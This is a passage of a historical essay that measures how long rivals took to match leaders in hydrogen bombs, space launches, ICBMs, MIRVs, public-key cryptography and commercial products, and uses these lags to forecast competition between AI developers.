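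A two-stage bomb uses an atomic bomb to compress fusion fuel. The atomic bomb sits at one end of a heavy case, and the fuel sits in a separate capsule at the other. Radiation from the atomic explosion reflects off the inside of the case and squeezes the capsule to many times its original density. This compression is far more powerful than any chemical explosive could produce, so designers can make the capsule, and the yield, very large. The physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed the idea in a report of 9 March 1951. Mike, its first test, yielded more than 10 megatons, at least 25 times as much as the Sloika.

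The Sloika and Mike both fail Bostrom's criterion that most of the power should come from fusion. About 20% of the Sloika's energy came from fusion and 80% from fission, and Wellerstein and Geist point out that Mike had the same proportions. Mike's designers had surrounded the fusion fuel with uranium, which the neutrons from fusion then split. By this criterion, the United States had no true fusion bomb in 1952 either, and Bostrom's 36 months would have no starting date. The number of stages is a better criterion, and it leaves his dates unchanged.

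Americans had political reasons to care whether the Sloika counted as a hydrogen bomb. Teller complained that Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, and others had wasted the American lead by holding up his work after the war, and an early Soviet hydrogen bomb would have supported his complaint. Hans Bethe, who disagreed with Teller, led the panel that analysed the fallout in September 1953 and concluded that the Sloika was a single-stage fission bomb with some help from fusion. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviets replied that the bomb was ready for use and that a bomber could carry it. The American weapons designer J. Carson Mark told an interviewer, "Want to call that a hydrogen bomb? Well, why not?"

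### The lag under each definition

Several other definitions are possible, and some reverse the order of the race. *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (Goncharov, 1997), by a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory, gives the American dates.

| Capability | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fusion in a bomb test | 9 May 1951 (George) | 12 August 1953 (Sloika) | 27 months |
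| Bomb of several hundred kilotons, by any method | 16 November 1952 (King) | 12 August 1953 (Sloika) | 9 months |
| Very large explosion with a substantial share of fusion | 1 November 1952 (Mike) | 12 August 1953 (Sloika) | 9 months |
| Two-stage device | 1 November 1952 (Mike) | 22 November 1955 (RDS-37) | 37 months |
| Two-stage design that an aircraft could carry | 1 March 1954 (Bravo) | 22 November 1955 (RDS-37) | 21 months |
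| Hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, if the Sloika counts | 1 March 1954 (Bravo) | 12 August 1953 (Sloika) | 7-month Soviet lead |
| Two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | 21 May 1956 (Cherokee) | 22 November 1955 (RDS-37) | 6-month Soviet lead |

Which of these figures to use depends on the question being asked, as in later disputes over whether one AI model has matched another. Mike showed that the two-stage principle worked, and the Soviet Union took 37 months to show the same. But Mike weighed some 80 tons, because it needed refrigeration equipment to keep its deuterium liquid, and was too heavy to use as a weapon. The United States did not test a deliverable two-stage design until 16 months after Mike, so its lead in usable weapons of this type was closer to 21 months. Bostrom wanted to know whether a frontrunner could use its lead to dominate everyone else, and for that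 purpose 21 months is the better figure.

Nine months is the right answer to the narrower question of how long the Soviet Union took to match the explosive power of King, a pure fission bomb. By the end of 1952, the United States could use fission alone to produce an explosion of several hundred kilotons, enough to destroy a city. The Soviet Union produced a comparable explosion with the Sloika the following August.

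But the Soviet Union still needed a better design than the Sloika. Its designers had hoped to build a Sloika of several megatons, but by the middle of 1954 they had found that a version small enough to deliver could hardly exceed half a megaton to one megaton without costly tritium. They designed a version predicted to yield 1.8 megatons, but RDS-37 needed only about a quarter as much nuclear explosive material. It yielded 1.6 megatons even though the designers had deliberately set it to half its full power. After it succeeded, they dismantled the large Sloikas for their materials. The nine-month figure is much too short for cheap bombs of several megatons, which are what made the hydrogen bomb such a change from the atomic bomb.

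### Where the three years went

A late decision can't explain the Soviet lag on the hydrogen bomb, though it explains most of the lag on the atomic bomb. On 31 January 1950, President Truman publicly ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that a Soviet committee discussed its own programme within four days, and that the Soviet government adopted a resolution on 26 February. The two commitments came less than a month apart, compared with 35 months for the atomic bomb. The Americans did have a head start of about four years in theoretical work, since they began studying the problem in 1942 and a Soviet team began in June 1946.

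That head start helped the United States less than it might seem, because much of the American work had gone into a design that failed. In this design, the "classical Super", an atomic bomb was meant to ignite one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and the reaction would then spread along it. Calculations by Ulam and others in 1950 indicated that this would not work. The Soviet Union worked on its own version, called the Tube, in parallel with the Sloika.

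The American report on the two-stage design dates from March 1951, and the earliest Soviet record of the idea is a memo of January 1954, 34 months later. The Americans took 20 months to get from the report to a test, and the Soviet Union took about 22 months to get from the memo to its own test, RDS-37. So nearly all of the lag was in having the idea, which Ord calls insight. What Ord calls grind had held up the Soviet Union in the race for the atomic bomb, since its scientists had the design almost four years before they had the plutonium.

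The Soviet Union was ahead in materials for a time. The best fusion fuel is lithium deuteride made with lithium-6, a light form of lithium. The compound is solid at ordinary temperatures, so a bomb containing it needs no refrigeration. Teller had suggested it in 1947, but the United States began building a plant to enrich lithium-6 only in May 1952, partly because powerful fission bombs such as King offered an alternative. It did not have enough lithium-6 for a deliverable two-stage weapon until the spring of 1954, whereas the Soviet Sloika had used the fuel in August 1953. The United States was therefore ahead in the main idea but behind in the fuel it needed to turn that idea into a weapon, which is why the Soviet lag shrinks from 37 months to 21 if only bombs that fit in an aircraft are counted.

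### How Soviet designers reached the two-stage idea

People have variously proposed that the Soviet Union stole the two-stage idea, inferred it from American fallout or invented it independently. The 34 months measure how long its spies took if it stole the idea, or how long a strong rival needs to repeat a discovery if its scientists worked it out.

The case for theft begins with Klaus Fuchs, who worked with John von Neumann in the spring of 1946 to design a new way to start the classical Super. Radiation from an atomic bomb would heat and compress a small amount of deuterium and tritium. Goncharov calls this the prototype of the Teller–Ulam design. Soviet documents show that Fuchs passed on a detailed account of it, so Soviet scientists had a version of the central idea years before they used it. American scientists argued about how much this mattered even before the Mike test. Teller thought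 the step from the 1946 work to the final design was fairly small, but Bethe thought Fuchs's information was irrelevant at best and might have misled the Soviet scientists.

The American record supports Bethe more than Teller. Los Alamos had the Fuchs and von Neumann proposal from 1946, but nobody saw how to build a bomb around radiation until five years later, after a new suggestion from Ulam. Goncharov adds that nobody in 1946 could do the calculations the idea required. If the scheme's inventors could not see how to get from it to a working bomb, a rival was unlikely to work that out from a description.

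Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in *The Nuclear Express* that a later and better-placed spy at Los Alamos gave Moscow the secret. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the declassified Soviet documents to support it. Even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American ones worked the same way, which they would have known if a spy had delivered the design. Wellerstein and Geist also note that Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers, later became a famous dissident. The security services would have gained by crediting a spy instead, but they never did.

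The fallout theory doesn't require a spy. Wind carries bomb debris to other countries, and the mix of isotopes in the debris depends on conditions inside the explosion. Hirsch and Mathews argued in 1990 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists website, 2025) that Mike's debris "may well" have revealed that the fuel had burned under strong compression. They found that Britain learned the key to its hydrogen bomb this way, after the United States gave it debris from the 1955 Soviet test. Oppenheimer and the science adviser Vannevar Bush had worried about such a leak before Mike and urged the government to delay the test.

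Debris from a test can reveal details of a bomb's design. Bethe's panel took about a month to work out from the Sloika's fallout which uranium the bomb contained, roughly how much fusion had occurred, and that the bomb had a single stage. Soviet scientists also collected dust from American tests, hoping to learn whether a bomb had been thermonuclear and what fuels it contained. But the timing makes it less likely that the idea came from Mike's debris. The Soviet memo came 14 months after the test, and in the meantime the designers built the Sloika and planned larger ones. They also already knew that their fuel needed more compression, but not how to produce it, and they could not have learned how from evidence that the Americans had achieved strong compression.

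The memo points towards independent invention. In it, Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketched a heavy box with an atomic bomb at one end and what looks like a Sloika at the other, and the title refers to compressing RDS-6s with another device. Wellerstein and Geist infer that the designers came to the two-stage bomb by asking what could squeeze a Sloika harder than chemical explosives. They first considered using the shock of an atomic explosion, and then its radiation. Ulam and Teller had taken much the same two steps in 1951. The Soviet designers could not say for certain which of them had thought of it first.

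Historians now generally accept that espionage helped the early Soviet work and that Soviet scientists developed the two-stage design largely on their own. *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996), another part of Goncharov's history, reaches a similar conclusion about the programme's beginnings. The documents come from a Russian weapons establishment that has reason to favour its own scientists and has not released all its records, so fallout analysis may still have contributed. If the design was largely independent, the hydrogen bomb is better evidence than the atomic bomb for how long a capable rival takes when it knows that something can be done but has no design to copy, which in this one case was about three years.

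### China: 32 months from fission to fusion

China tested its first fission bomb on 16 October 1964 and its first full-scale two-stage bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months later. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union more than six. By Bostrom's dates, it took Britain about five years and France about eight. France had tested a fission bomb four years before China, but it didn't test a fusion bomb until 1968, so China overtook it.

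China's bomb was also closer to a finished weapon than Mike. A bomber dropped it by parachute, and it yielded 3.3 megatons. Chinese designers had tested a layered bomb like the Sloika in May 1966, mainly to check their computer simulations. They tested the full two-stage bomb 13 months later, a step that had taken the Soviet Union 27 months.

China's hydrogen bomb took longer to develop than the 32 months between the country's first fission test and its first hydrogen bomb test. Chinese scientists began research on fusion weapons in 1961, three years before the fission test, as the country's alliance with the Soviet Union was breaking down. They needed about six years from then, compared with roughly ten for the Americans and nine for the Soviets. They also knew throughout that a hydrogen bomb was possible, because three countries had already built one.

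A follower that moves fast can still be a long way behind. China trailed the United States by just over 19 years on the fission bomb and still by more than 14 years on the two-stage bomb. The lag shrank because China went from the first to the second in little more than a third of the time the United States had taken. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time, and these figures illustrate the difference. In October 1964, when China had its fission bomb, an American forecaster who assumed that it would repeat the American pace would have expected its hydrogen bomb in early 1972, more than four years too late.

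## Satellites, human spaceflight and missiles

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both set out to build rockets that could carry a hydrogen bomb. The last four technologies in Bostrom's table grew out of that work. Three of them have the shortest lags in the table, and one has the longest. The lags again depend on how each technology is defined, and for the missile, changing the definition also changes which country led.

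| Capability | Soviet Union | United States | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | 4 October 1957 | 31 January 1958 | Soviet, 4 months |
| Person in space | 12 April 1961 | 5 May 1961 | Soviet, under 1 month |
| Person in orbit | 12 April 1961 | 20 February 1962 | Soviet, 10 months |
| ICBM flight over full range | August 1957 | November 1958 | Soviet, 15 months |
| ICBM in service | January 1960 | September 1959 | American, 4 months |
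| MIRV flight test | 1973 | August 1968 | American, about 5 years |
| MIRV in service | 1975 | 1970 | American, about 5 years |

### Satellites

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States followed with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 119 days later. The United States could probably have launched first if its government had picked a different rocket in 1955.

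In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. A committee under the engineer Homer Stewart then chose the launcher. NASA's *Selecting a Satellite Plan* describes the two serious candidates. The Army offered Orbiter, which put clusters of small solid-fuel rockets on top of its Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory offered a new three-stage rocket, later called Vanguard, to be developed from a research rocket. On 3 August three members voted for the Navy and two for the Army. Two more said they were not missile experts and joined the majority, and an eighth, who reportedly favoured the Army, was ill.

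The majority liked the Navy's scientific instruments and tracking system, thought its design had more room for growth, and wanted to keep the satellite separate from the missile programmes. Members would have preferred to put the Navy's instruments on the Army's rocket, but they thought no service would give money or staff to a project that brought credit to another. Popular Science's *The Interservice Rivalry that Delayed America's First Satellite Launch* puts more weight on the Redstone's origins in the German V-2 and on Wernher von Braun, the former Nazi engineer who led the Army team. Stewart admitted that some members disliked the rocket's German origins, but he said this had little effect on the vote.

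The Army protested that it could make a first orbital flight in January 1957 and warned that the Soviet Union might be ready by then, but the government turned down the Army's offer. The Navy's Milton Rosen privately thought his team would need 30 months, but he promised 18 because the Army was promising 18. Vanguard put a satellite into orbit on 17 March 1958, 30 months after the official decision, as Rosen had privately estimated.

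Von Braun's team kept working on its rocket under another name. According to Time's *Space*, the team was ordered to forget about satellites but got permission to build a dozen rockets, called Jupiter-Cs, as test vehicles for a missile. On 20 September 1956, more than a year before Sputnik, the first Jupiter-C reached a height of 682 miles and flew 3,350 miles downrange with a dummy fourth stage. According to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, it was almost identical to the rocket that launched Explorer 1 and needed only a working fourth stage to reach orbit. The Army stored a sister rocket and later used it to launch Explorer 1.

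The 1956 rocket reached about 13,000 miles per hour, and a satellite in low orbit needs about 17,500, so a working fourth stage had to supply the rest. That stage could have failed, as it did on the Army's second satellite launch in March 1958, when it did not ignite and Explorer 2 fell into the Atlantic. NASA's *Success-and After* counts four successes in the Army's nine satellite attempts up to the end of 1959. At that rate, three attempts before October 1957 would have given the Army about an 83% chance of at least one success. The calculation is crude, since some of the nine used a later rocket, but the Army would more likely than not have beaten Sputnik.

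After Sputnik, American leaders said that they had not been racing. Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts in the Development of an Earth Satellite*, conceded that combining the satellite with military programmes could have put one into orbit already, but said this would have harmed the scientific work and the missile programmes. The next day Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the National Security Council (1957) that launching first had never been a major American objective, but had been a Soviet aim from the start. The choice of Vanguard two years earlier, against the Army's explicit warning, supports their account, although officials who had just been beaten had an obvious reason to deny that they were racing.

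The U.S. government got a satellite quickly once it wanted one. The Army's *SMDC History* recounts that on the evening of Sputnik's launch, von Braun said he could launch a satellite within 60 days of an order, and his commander, General John Medaris, changed this to 90. The order came on 8 November, after a second Sputnik, and Explorer 1 flew 84 days later. The government had therefore taken 35 days to decide, out of the 119 between the first Sputnik and Explorer 1. Medaris didn't wait for the order and told von Braun the day after Sputnik's launch to start preparing the stored rocket.

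Explorer 1 weighed about 31 pounds, compared with 184 for Sputnik. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik on its intercontinental missile, while the Army had used a lengthened version of a much smaller missile. The Soviet lead was longer than four months when measured by the weight each country could put into orbit.

Sputnik shocked the American public but did not surprise the intelligence agencies. In November 1956 they had estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite at any time after November 1957, and Sputnik went up one month before that date. The Soviet atomic bomb had come ten months before their earliest estimated date.

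### The first people in space

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and Alan Shepard flew 23 days later. Bostrom's lag of one month comes from these two flights, but only Gagarin reached orbit. Shepard went up about 116 miles and came down in the Atlantic after 15 minutes. His top speed was a little over 5,000 miles per hour. Orbital speed is more than three times that, so each pound in orbit has over ten times as much kinetic energy.

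John Glenn became the first American to orbit on 20 February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet cosmonaut Gherman Titov had already made a harder flight, spending a day in orbit in August 1961, and no American did the same until Gordon Cooper in May 1963, 21 months later. One month is a fair estimate of the Soviet lead in sending a person into space at all, but ten months is a better estimate for orbital flight, the capability that Gagarin demonstrated.

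The difference came from the rockets. Gagarin's launcher was a version of the missile that had carried Sputnik. Shepard's Redstone could lift a capsule into space but not into orbit. Glenn needed an Atlas, the American intercontinental missile, which had a poor early record, and NASA had to make it safe enough to carry a person.

Shepard might also have flown before Gagarin. In January 1961 a Redstone carrying a chimpanzee flew higher and faster than planned, and von Braun's team insisted on another test without a passenger. That test took place on 24 March, when Shepard could otherwise have flown. Without it, the table might show the United States leading in human launch by about three weeks.

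Neither country could have copied the other in the 23 days between Gagarin's flight and Shepard's, whichever had gone first. NASA had begun Project Mercury, which produced both American flights, in 1958, and Shepard's capsule was ready before Gagarin flew. The lag therefore shows how close together two separate projects finished, and can't be used to estimate how fast a follower can imitate a leader.

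### Intercontinental missiles and the missile gap

Bostrom counts a country as having an ICBM only once it has deployed one, which puts the United States four months ahead of the Soviet Union. The usual dates fit his figure. The US Air Force declared the Atlas operational in September 1959, and the Soviet Union formally accepted its R-7 into service in January 1960. But the Soviet Union led by 15 months in flight tests, since the R-7 first flew its full range in August 1957 and the Atlas did so on 28 November 1958.

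Neither date is the only reasonable choice. The dummy warhead on the first successful R-7 flight broke up during re-entry, so the missile had the required range but could not yet have delivered a bomb. Deployment, however, depended as much on a government's priorities as on its engineers' abilities. The R-7 used liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in the tanks, and it needed an enormous launch pad. The Soviet Union built few launch sites for it and put its effort into a better successor.

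The Soviet Union flew its missile first largely because it began serious work earlier. At the same council meeting, CIA director Allen Dulles said that the Soviet Union had concentrated on guided missiles more heavily than the United States since 1945. Eisenhower agreed, adding that the United States had made no all-out effort until a committee under James Killian reported to the council in 1955.

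American planners had hesitated partly because early designs required a missile to carry a heavy bomb and land it close to its target. Hydrogen bombs relaxed both requirements. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian* reported that light warheads of megaton yield, doubted four years earlier, were now a reality. A bomb that powerful could also miss by miles and still destroy its target. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter writes in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* that a drastic loosening of the accuracy requirement made the American programme feasible. Soviet designers had sized the R-7 for a much heavier warhead, which is why it lifted satellites so well.

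Sputnik made the Soviet lead look larger than it was. In *The President's News Conference* (1957), Eisenhower told a reporter that the satellite and the Soviet missile test were related only indirectly. This was true of the American satellite, which had its own rocket, but Sputnik was launched on a version of the Soviet missile. Many Americans concluded that a country with such rockets would soon have a large force of them. In the summer of 1958, Air Force and CIA analysts thought that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1961. With that many, it might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. People called the expected American shortfall the "missile gap".

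In 1961 the missile gap favoured the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, on that year's National Intelligence Estimate. The estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. Analysts had wrongly predicted the size of the Soviet force from the Soviet lead in the first test, when the Soviet Union had decided not to build many missiles of that generation.

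The *Bulletin* overstates its case when it argues that the mistake led to an American sprint that hastened the arrival of ICBMs. The all-out American programme began before Sputnik, and the Atlas had flown its full range by the end of 1958. Fear of a gap had more influence on how many missiles the United States later built. The article is more convincing when it warns that software may be harder to verify than missiles, since American intelligence took years to count even missiles that sat in the open at one site.

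American officials first expected a rapid Soviet build-up that did not happen, then repeatedly underestimated the large one that did. Wohlstetter examined 51 later predictions of Soviet missile and bomber forces by two American defense secretaries. Soviet forces exceeded the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases and the top of the range in 42.

### Several warheads on one missile

The last entry in the table, the MIRV missile, has a long lag under any sensible definition. A MIRV missile carries its warheads on a small powered platform called a bus. After the main rocket burns out, the bus adjusts its speed and direction and releases a warhead, which falls towards its target, then adjusts its course again and releases the next. Earlier missiles with several warheads dropped them all around a single target.

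The United States wanted MIRVs partly to get past Soviet missile defences, by giving them more warheads to stop, and partly to cover more targets without buying more missiles. It first tested them in August 1968 and deployed them in 1970. The Soviet Union first tested them in 1973 and, by Bostrom's dates, deployed them in 1975. Both countries took about two years to go from testing to deployment, so the Soviet Union was already five years behind when it began testing.

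The Soviet Union already knew of the idea in those years, because American officials had talked about MIRVs in public since 1967, and it had plenty of rocket power to lift a bus. The hardest part was probably guidance. Warheads that share a missile have to be small, and a smaller warhead has to land closer to its target. The American Minuteman II carried one warhead of 1.2 megatons, while its successor carried three of 170 kilotons each. The distance at which blast destroys a given target grows with the cube root of the explosive yield, so each new warhead had a reach of (0.17/1.2)^(1/3), or about 52%, of the old one, and had to land about twice as close to threaten the same hardened target.

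American guidance had become far more accurate by then. According to Wohlstetter, planners in the 1950s expected half of their ICBMs to miss by more than three to five nautical miles, and so to land outside a circle of 28 to 80 square miles. By 1974 the corresponding circle measured tenths of a square mile. This accuracy required precise gyroscopes and accelerometers, and a computer small enough to fly in the missile. Minuteman missiles had carried digital computers since the early 1960s, but no Soviet ICBM did until the MIRV missiles of the 1970s. A foreign observer can learn from a flight test that a bus works, but not how to manufacture its instruments.

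The Soviet Union also had other priorities. In the late 1960s it was building missiles in large numbers, and it later deployed more than the United States. Its missiles were big enough to carry very powerful warheads, so they did not need to be as accurate. The 1972 arms agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, which gave both sides a stronger reason to want MIRVs. It is unclear how much of the five-year lag came from difficulty and how much from lack of urgency, but the late arrival of onboard computers suggests that a determined effort would still have taken years.

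The American lead in MIRVs, the longest in Bostrom's table, did not bring the United States dominance. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) explains that MIRVs in vulnerable silos tempt an enemy to strike first, because one or two incoming warheads can destroy many. When the Soviet Union caught up, its heavier missiles could carry up to ten warheads each, and American planners began to worry about their own silos.

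### What made the lags short or long

A follower's lag is how much later it starts plus how much longer it takes. A late start accounted for most of the Soviet lag on the atomic bomb, but in the rocket races neither side waited for the other to succeed. The United States had announced its satellite program more than two years before Sputnik, and it was already developing the Atlas when the R-7 flew. When both projects are well under way, they finish close together, and a committee vote or one extra test flight can reverse the order.

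The three short lags are poor evidence that followers copy quickly. In each case the delay depended on what the follower still lacked. Only the satellite was much of a reaction to the leader's success, and Explorer 1 launched 84 days after the order because the Army had a nearly complete rocket in storage and needed little more than a live fourth stage and a satellite. Glenn's flight took longer because the Redstone was too weak and the Atlas was not yet safe. For MIRVs, the Soviet Union had the large rockets but still had to develop the guidance.

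The follower's priorities could outweigh all of this. The United States launched its satellite second although it had most of the means to launch first, and the Soviet Union deployed four missiles although it could have built many more. The dates in the table show when a government finished something, which may be long after it could have. Forecasting from them would require knowing whether the rival already has a programme, which parts it lacks and how badly it wants to win.

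The superpowers could at least get some of that information by observing each other's rocket tests. Chyba contrasts missile defence, which a country must test in view of its rivals, with AI, where a government's advances would probably stay hidden until used, and perhaps even afterwards, unless spies found them.

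## Secret mathematics and commercial inventions

In *A Decisive Strategic Advantage?*, the chapter with his weapons table, Bostrom suggested that public-key cryptography may be a closer parallel to AI than bombs or missiles, because a rival needed little more than an idea to match it. Unlike the leaders in the six Cold War races, the leader in public-key cryptography kept its success secret.

### Public-key cryptography

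Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to carry from one to the other. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Simon Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* compares it to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at every post office and keeps the only key, so Alice can lock a box for him without having the key. The mathematical padlock is an operation that is easy to do and very hard to undo. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, p and q, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product, n. In the RSA method, Bob publishes n and another number, e. Alice turns her message m into c = m^e mod n, the remainder when m^e is divided by n. Bob recovers the message as c^d mod n, using a number d that he can calculate because he knows p and q.

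James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. No one at GCHQ found a practical mathematical method for it until 1973, when Clifford Cocks devised what was essentially RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a second method, close to Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. The public versions are named after the researchers who published them.

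| Discovery | At GCHQ, in secret | In public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general idea | January 1970 (Ellis) | April 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 75 months |
| RSA | November 1973 (Cocks) | 1978 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 4 to 5 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 (Williamson) | 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |

The British dates are for internal reports and the American ones for publication, so the lags between the discoveries themselves were somewhat shorter. Even so, 75 months is longer than any of Bostrom's six weapons and space lags. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know about the British work, so they had no leaks to learn from and no proof that the problem could be solved. Soviet physicists, who knew that the Americans had a hydrogen bomb, took 34 months to reach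 the two-stage design. The comparison suggests that a leader gains time by hiding its success, but it can't show how much, because the Soviet designers were also working urgently for their government, while Diffie and Hellman were not in a race with GCHQ. The 75 months also include any time when nobody outside government was working on the problem.

Known cases probably understate how long a well-kept secret lasts. Historians can measure a secret lead only if the secret comes out, and GCHQ had less to lose by disclosing its work once academics had published the same results. A secret discovery that nobody has repeated would probably still be secret, so it would be missing from any list of such leads.

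The academics moved faster once they had started. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, whereas the academics got from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA in less than three years. An obvious explanation is that Diffie and Hellman had published the problem, so any mathematician could work on it, while Ellis could ask only colleagues with clearance.

GCHQ also got very little from its lead. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis met Diffie in 1982 and told him, "you did more with it than we did". Cocks said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency had seriously considered using his method and had concluded, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Both may be right. Ellis had wanted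 a cheaper way to distribute keys, and a method that cost more than couriers did not meet that need. Other uses, such as digital signatures, mattered more to people outside the agency.

Ellis did not explain the remark, because the work was still classified. He gives the reason for such secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Most scientists want to publish first because their work gains value by spreading, but cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. GCHQ did not publish the papers until December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. For more than 21 years, anyone working from the public record would have named the wrong leader and calculated a lag with the wrong sign.

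### How long new products went without a competitor

Software was the other case Bostrom thought was close to AI, but he had no lag times for it because competing systems are hard to compare. Economists who study commercial inventions avoid part of this problem by recording when a competitor enters the market, whether or not its product is as good.

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) has the longest series. For each of 46 major product innovations in the United States, it measures the time from commercial introduction to when later competitors began to enter the market. This is a nearest-rival lag, like Bostrom's. The lag averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

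There were reasons to expect the interval to lengthen as well as reasons to expect it to shrink. Agarwal and Gort attribute the fall largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the cost advantage of being first. Growing markets also contributed, presumably because a larger market has room for a second seller. Their result is better support for Bostrom's claim that lags have narrowed than his own examples of silk and porcelain, because they applied one measure to one economy throughout.

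But the interval ends when a competitor starts selling, so it includes the time competitors spent deciding whether to enter the market. A firm might have been able to copy a product for years before it expected to profit from doing so. Two superpowers, or two AI companies that each see the other's product as a threat, would not wait. On the other hand, the first competitor's product may have been much worse than the original, in which case matching the original took longer.

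### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield studied an earlier stage, when rivals learn what a firm is doing. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he collected data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

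If development takes longer than 18 months, rivals will typically hear about the project before the product exists. They can then commit to their own projects without waiting for a public success, whereas Stalin committed fully to the atomic bomb only after one.

A firm that hears about a rival's new product still needs time to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study, by him and his colleagues, of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared the time and money an innovator spent, from the start of applied research to the product's launch, with what a legal imitator spent on the same steps. They used actual imitations for 34 products and detailed estimates from the innovating firm for the other 14. The imitator needed about 70% of the innovator's time and 65% of its money.

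Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% as long as the innovator or more time than the innovator. For one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that did not appear in its patents. Patents gave limited protection, and competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

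Mansfield's two averages allow a rough estimate of the lag. If the leader needs T months to develop a product, and the rival starts s months after the leader and needs 0.7T, then the lag is s + 0.7T − T, or s − 0.3T. Take a leader that needs two years:

| When the rival starts | s in months | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| When the leader's decision leaks | 12 to 18 | 5 to 11 |
| When the leader launches | 24 | 17 |
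| A year after the launch, when the details have leaked | 36 | 29 |

The calculation combines different samples, assumes that the rival acts at once, and treats the decision to develop as the start of the leader's work. It is mainly useful for showing how much the lag depends on when the rival starts, as with rockets and bombs. In this example, a rival that waits for the details lags at least two and a half times as long as one that starts on the first reliable rumour.

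Some rivals also learn faster than others. Mansfield reports that firms with relatively large research budgets tend to adopt others' technology quickly, and he thinks research serves partly to keep watch on competitors. In coal, steel, railways and brewing, more than ten years generally passed before all the major American firms had begun using an important new technique. As with the atomic bomb, the last follower takes many times as long as the first.

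A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to measure how quickly ideas spread and found longer lags. Its main figure, the most common delay between firms, was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations will always trail the leaks that Mansfield asked about, because a firm that cites an idea has already done some work with it and written that work up. The more informative result is that findings by scientists, who compete to publish first, spread about 50% faster than technology from the same companies.

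### Commercial evidence compared with the weapons table

Two AI releases offer a quick test of these figures. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors took up to about a year to match it. It released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and competitors matched it in about four months. A forecaster with good evidence should therefore have predicted a lag of roughly 4 to 12 months.

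| Basis for the forecast | Predicted lag |
|---|---|
| Weapons and space table, median | 20 months |
| Weapons and space table, short and long clusters | About 3 months or about 4 years |
| Competitive entry, 1967 to 1986 | 41 months |
| Competitive entry, trend continued to 2023 | About 10 months |
| Leakage of a new product's details | Up to about 12 months |
| Leaked decision plus imitation time, two-year project | 5 to 11 months |

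Agarwal and Gort's figure of 3.4 years, used directly, would have been a worse forecast than the median of the weapons table. Extrapolating their trend gives a better one. The interval fell from 33 years to 3.4 over about three-quarters of a century, so it halved roughly every 23 years, and two more halvings bring it down to about ten months. But few people would have trusted the trend to continue unchanged for four decades beyond the data, and the decline could easily have slowed as the interval approached the minimum time needed to build a product.

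Mansfield's survey would have predicted the AI gaps better than the weapons table. A forecast of "about a year", taken from the survey, would have been close for GPT-4 and too high for o1-preview. The weapons table includes lags of four months, but also one of 60 months, and it gives no way to tell which kind of race AI would be. The survey at least covers competing companies whose employees change jobs, attend the same conferences and buy from the same suppliers. Its accuracy may still be partly luck, because it measured when rivals knew about a product, while the AI gaps measure when they had an equivalent one.

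### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

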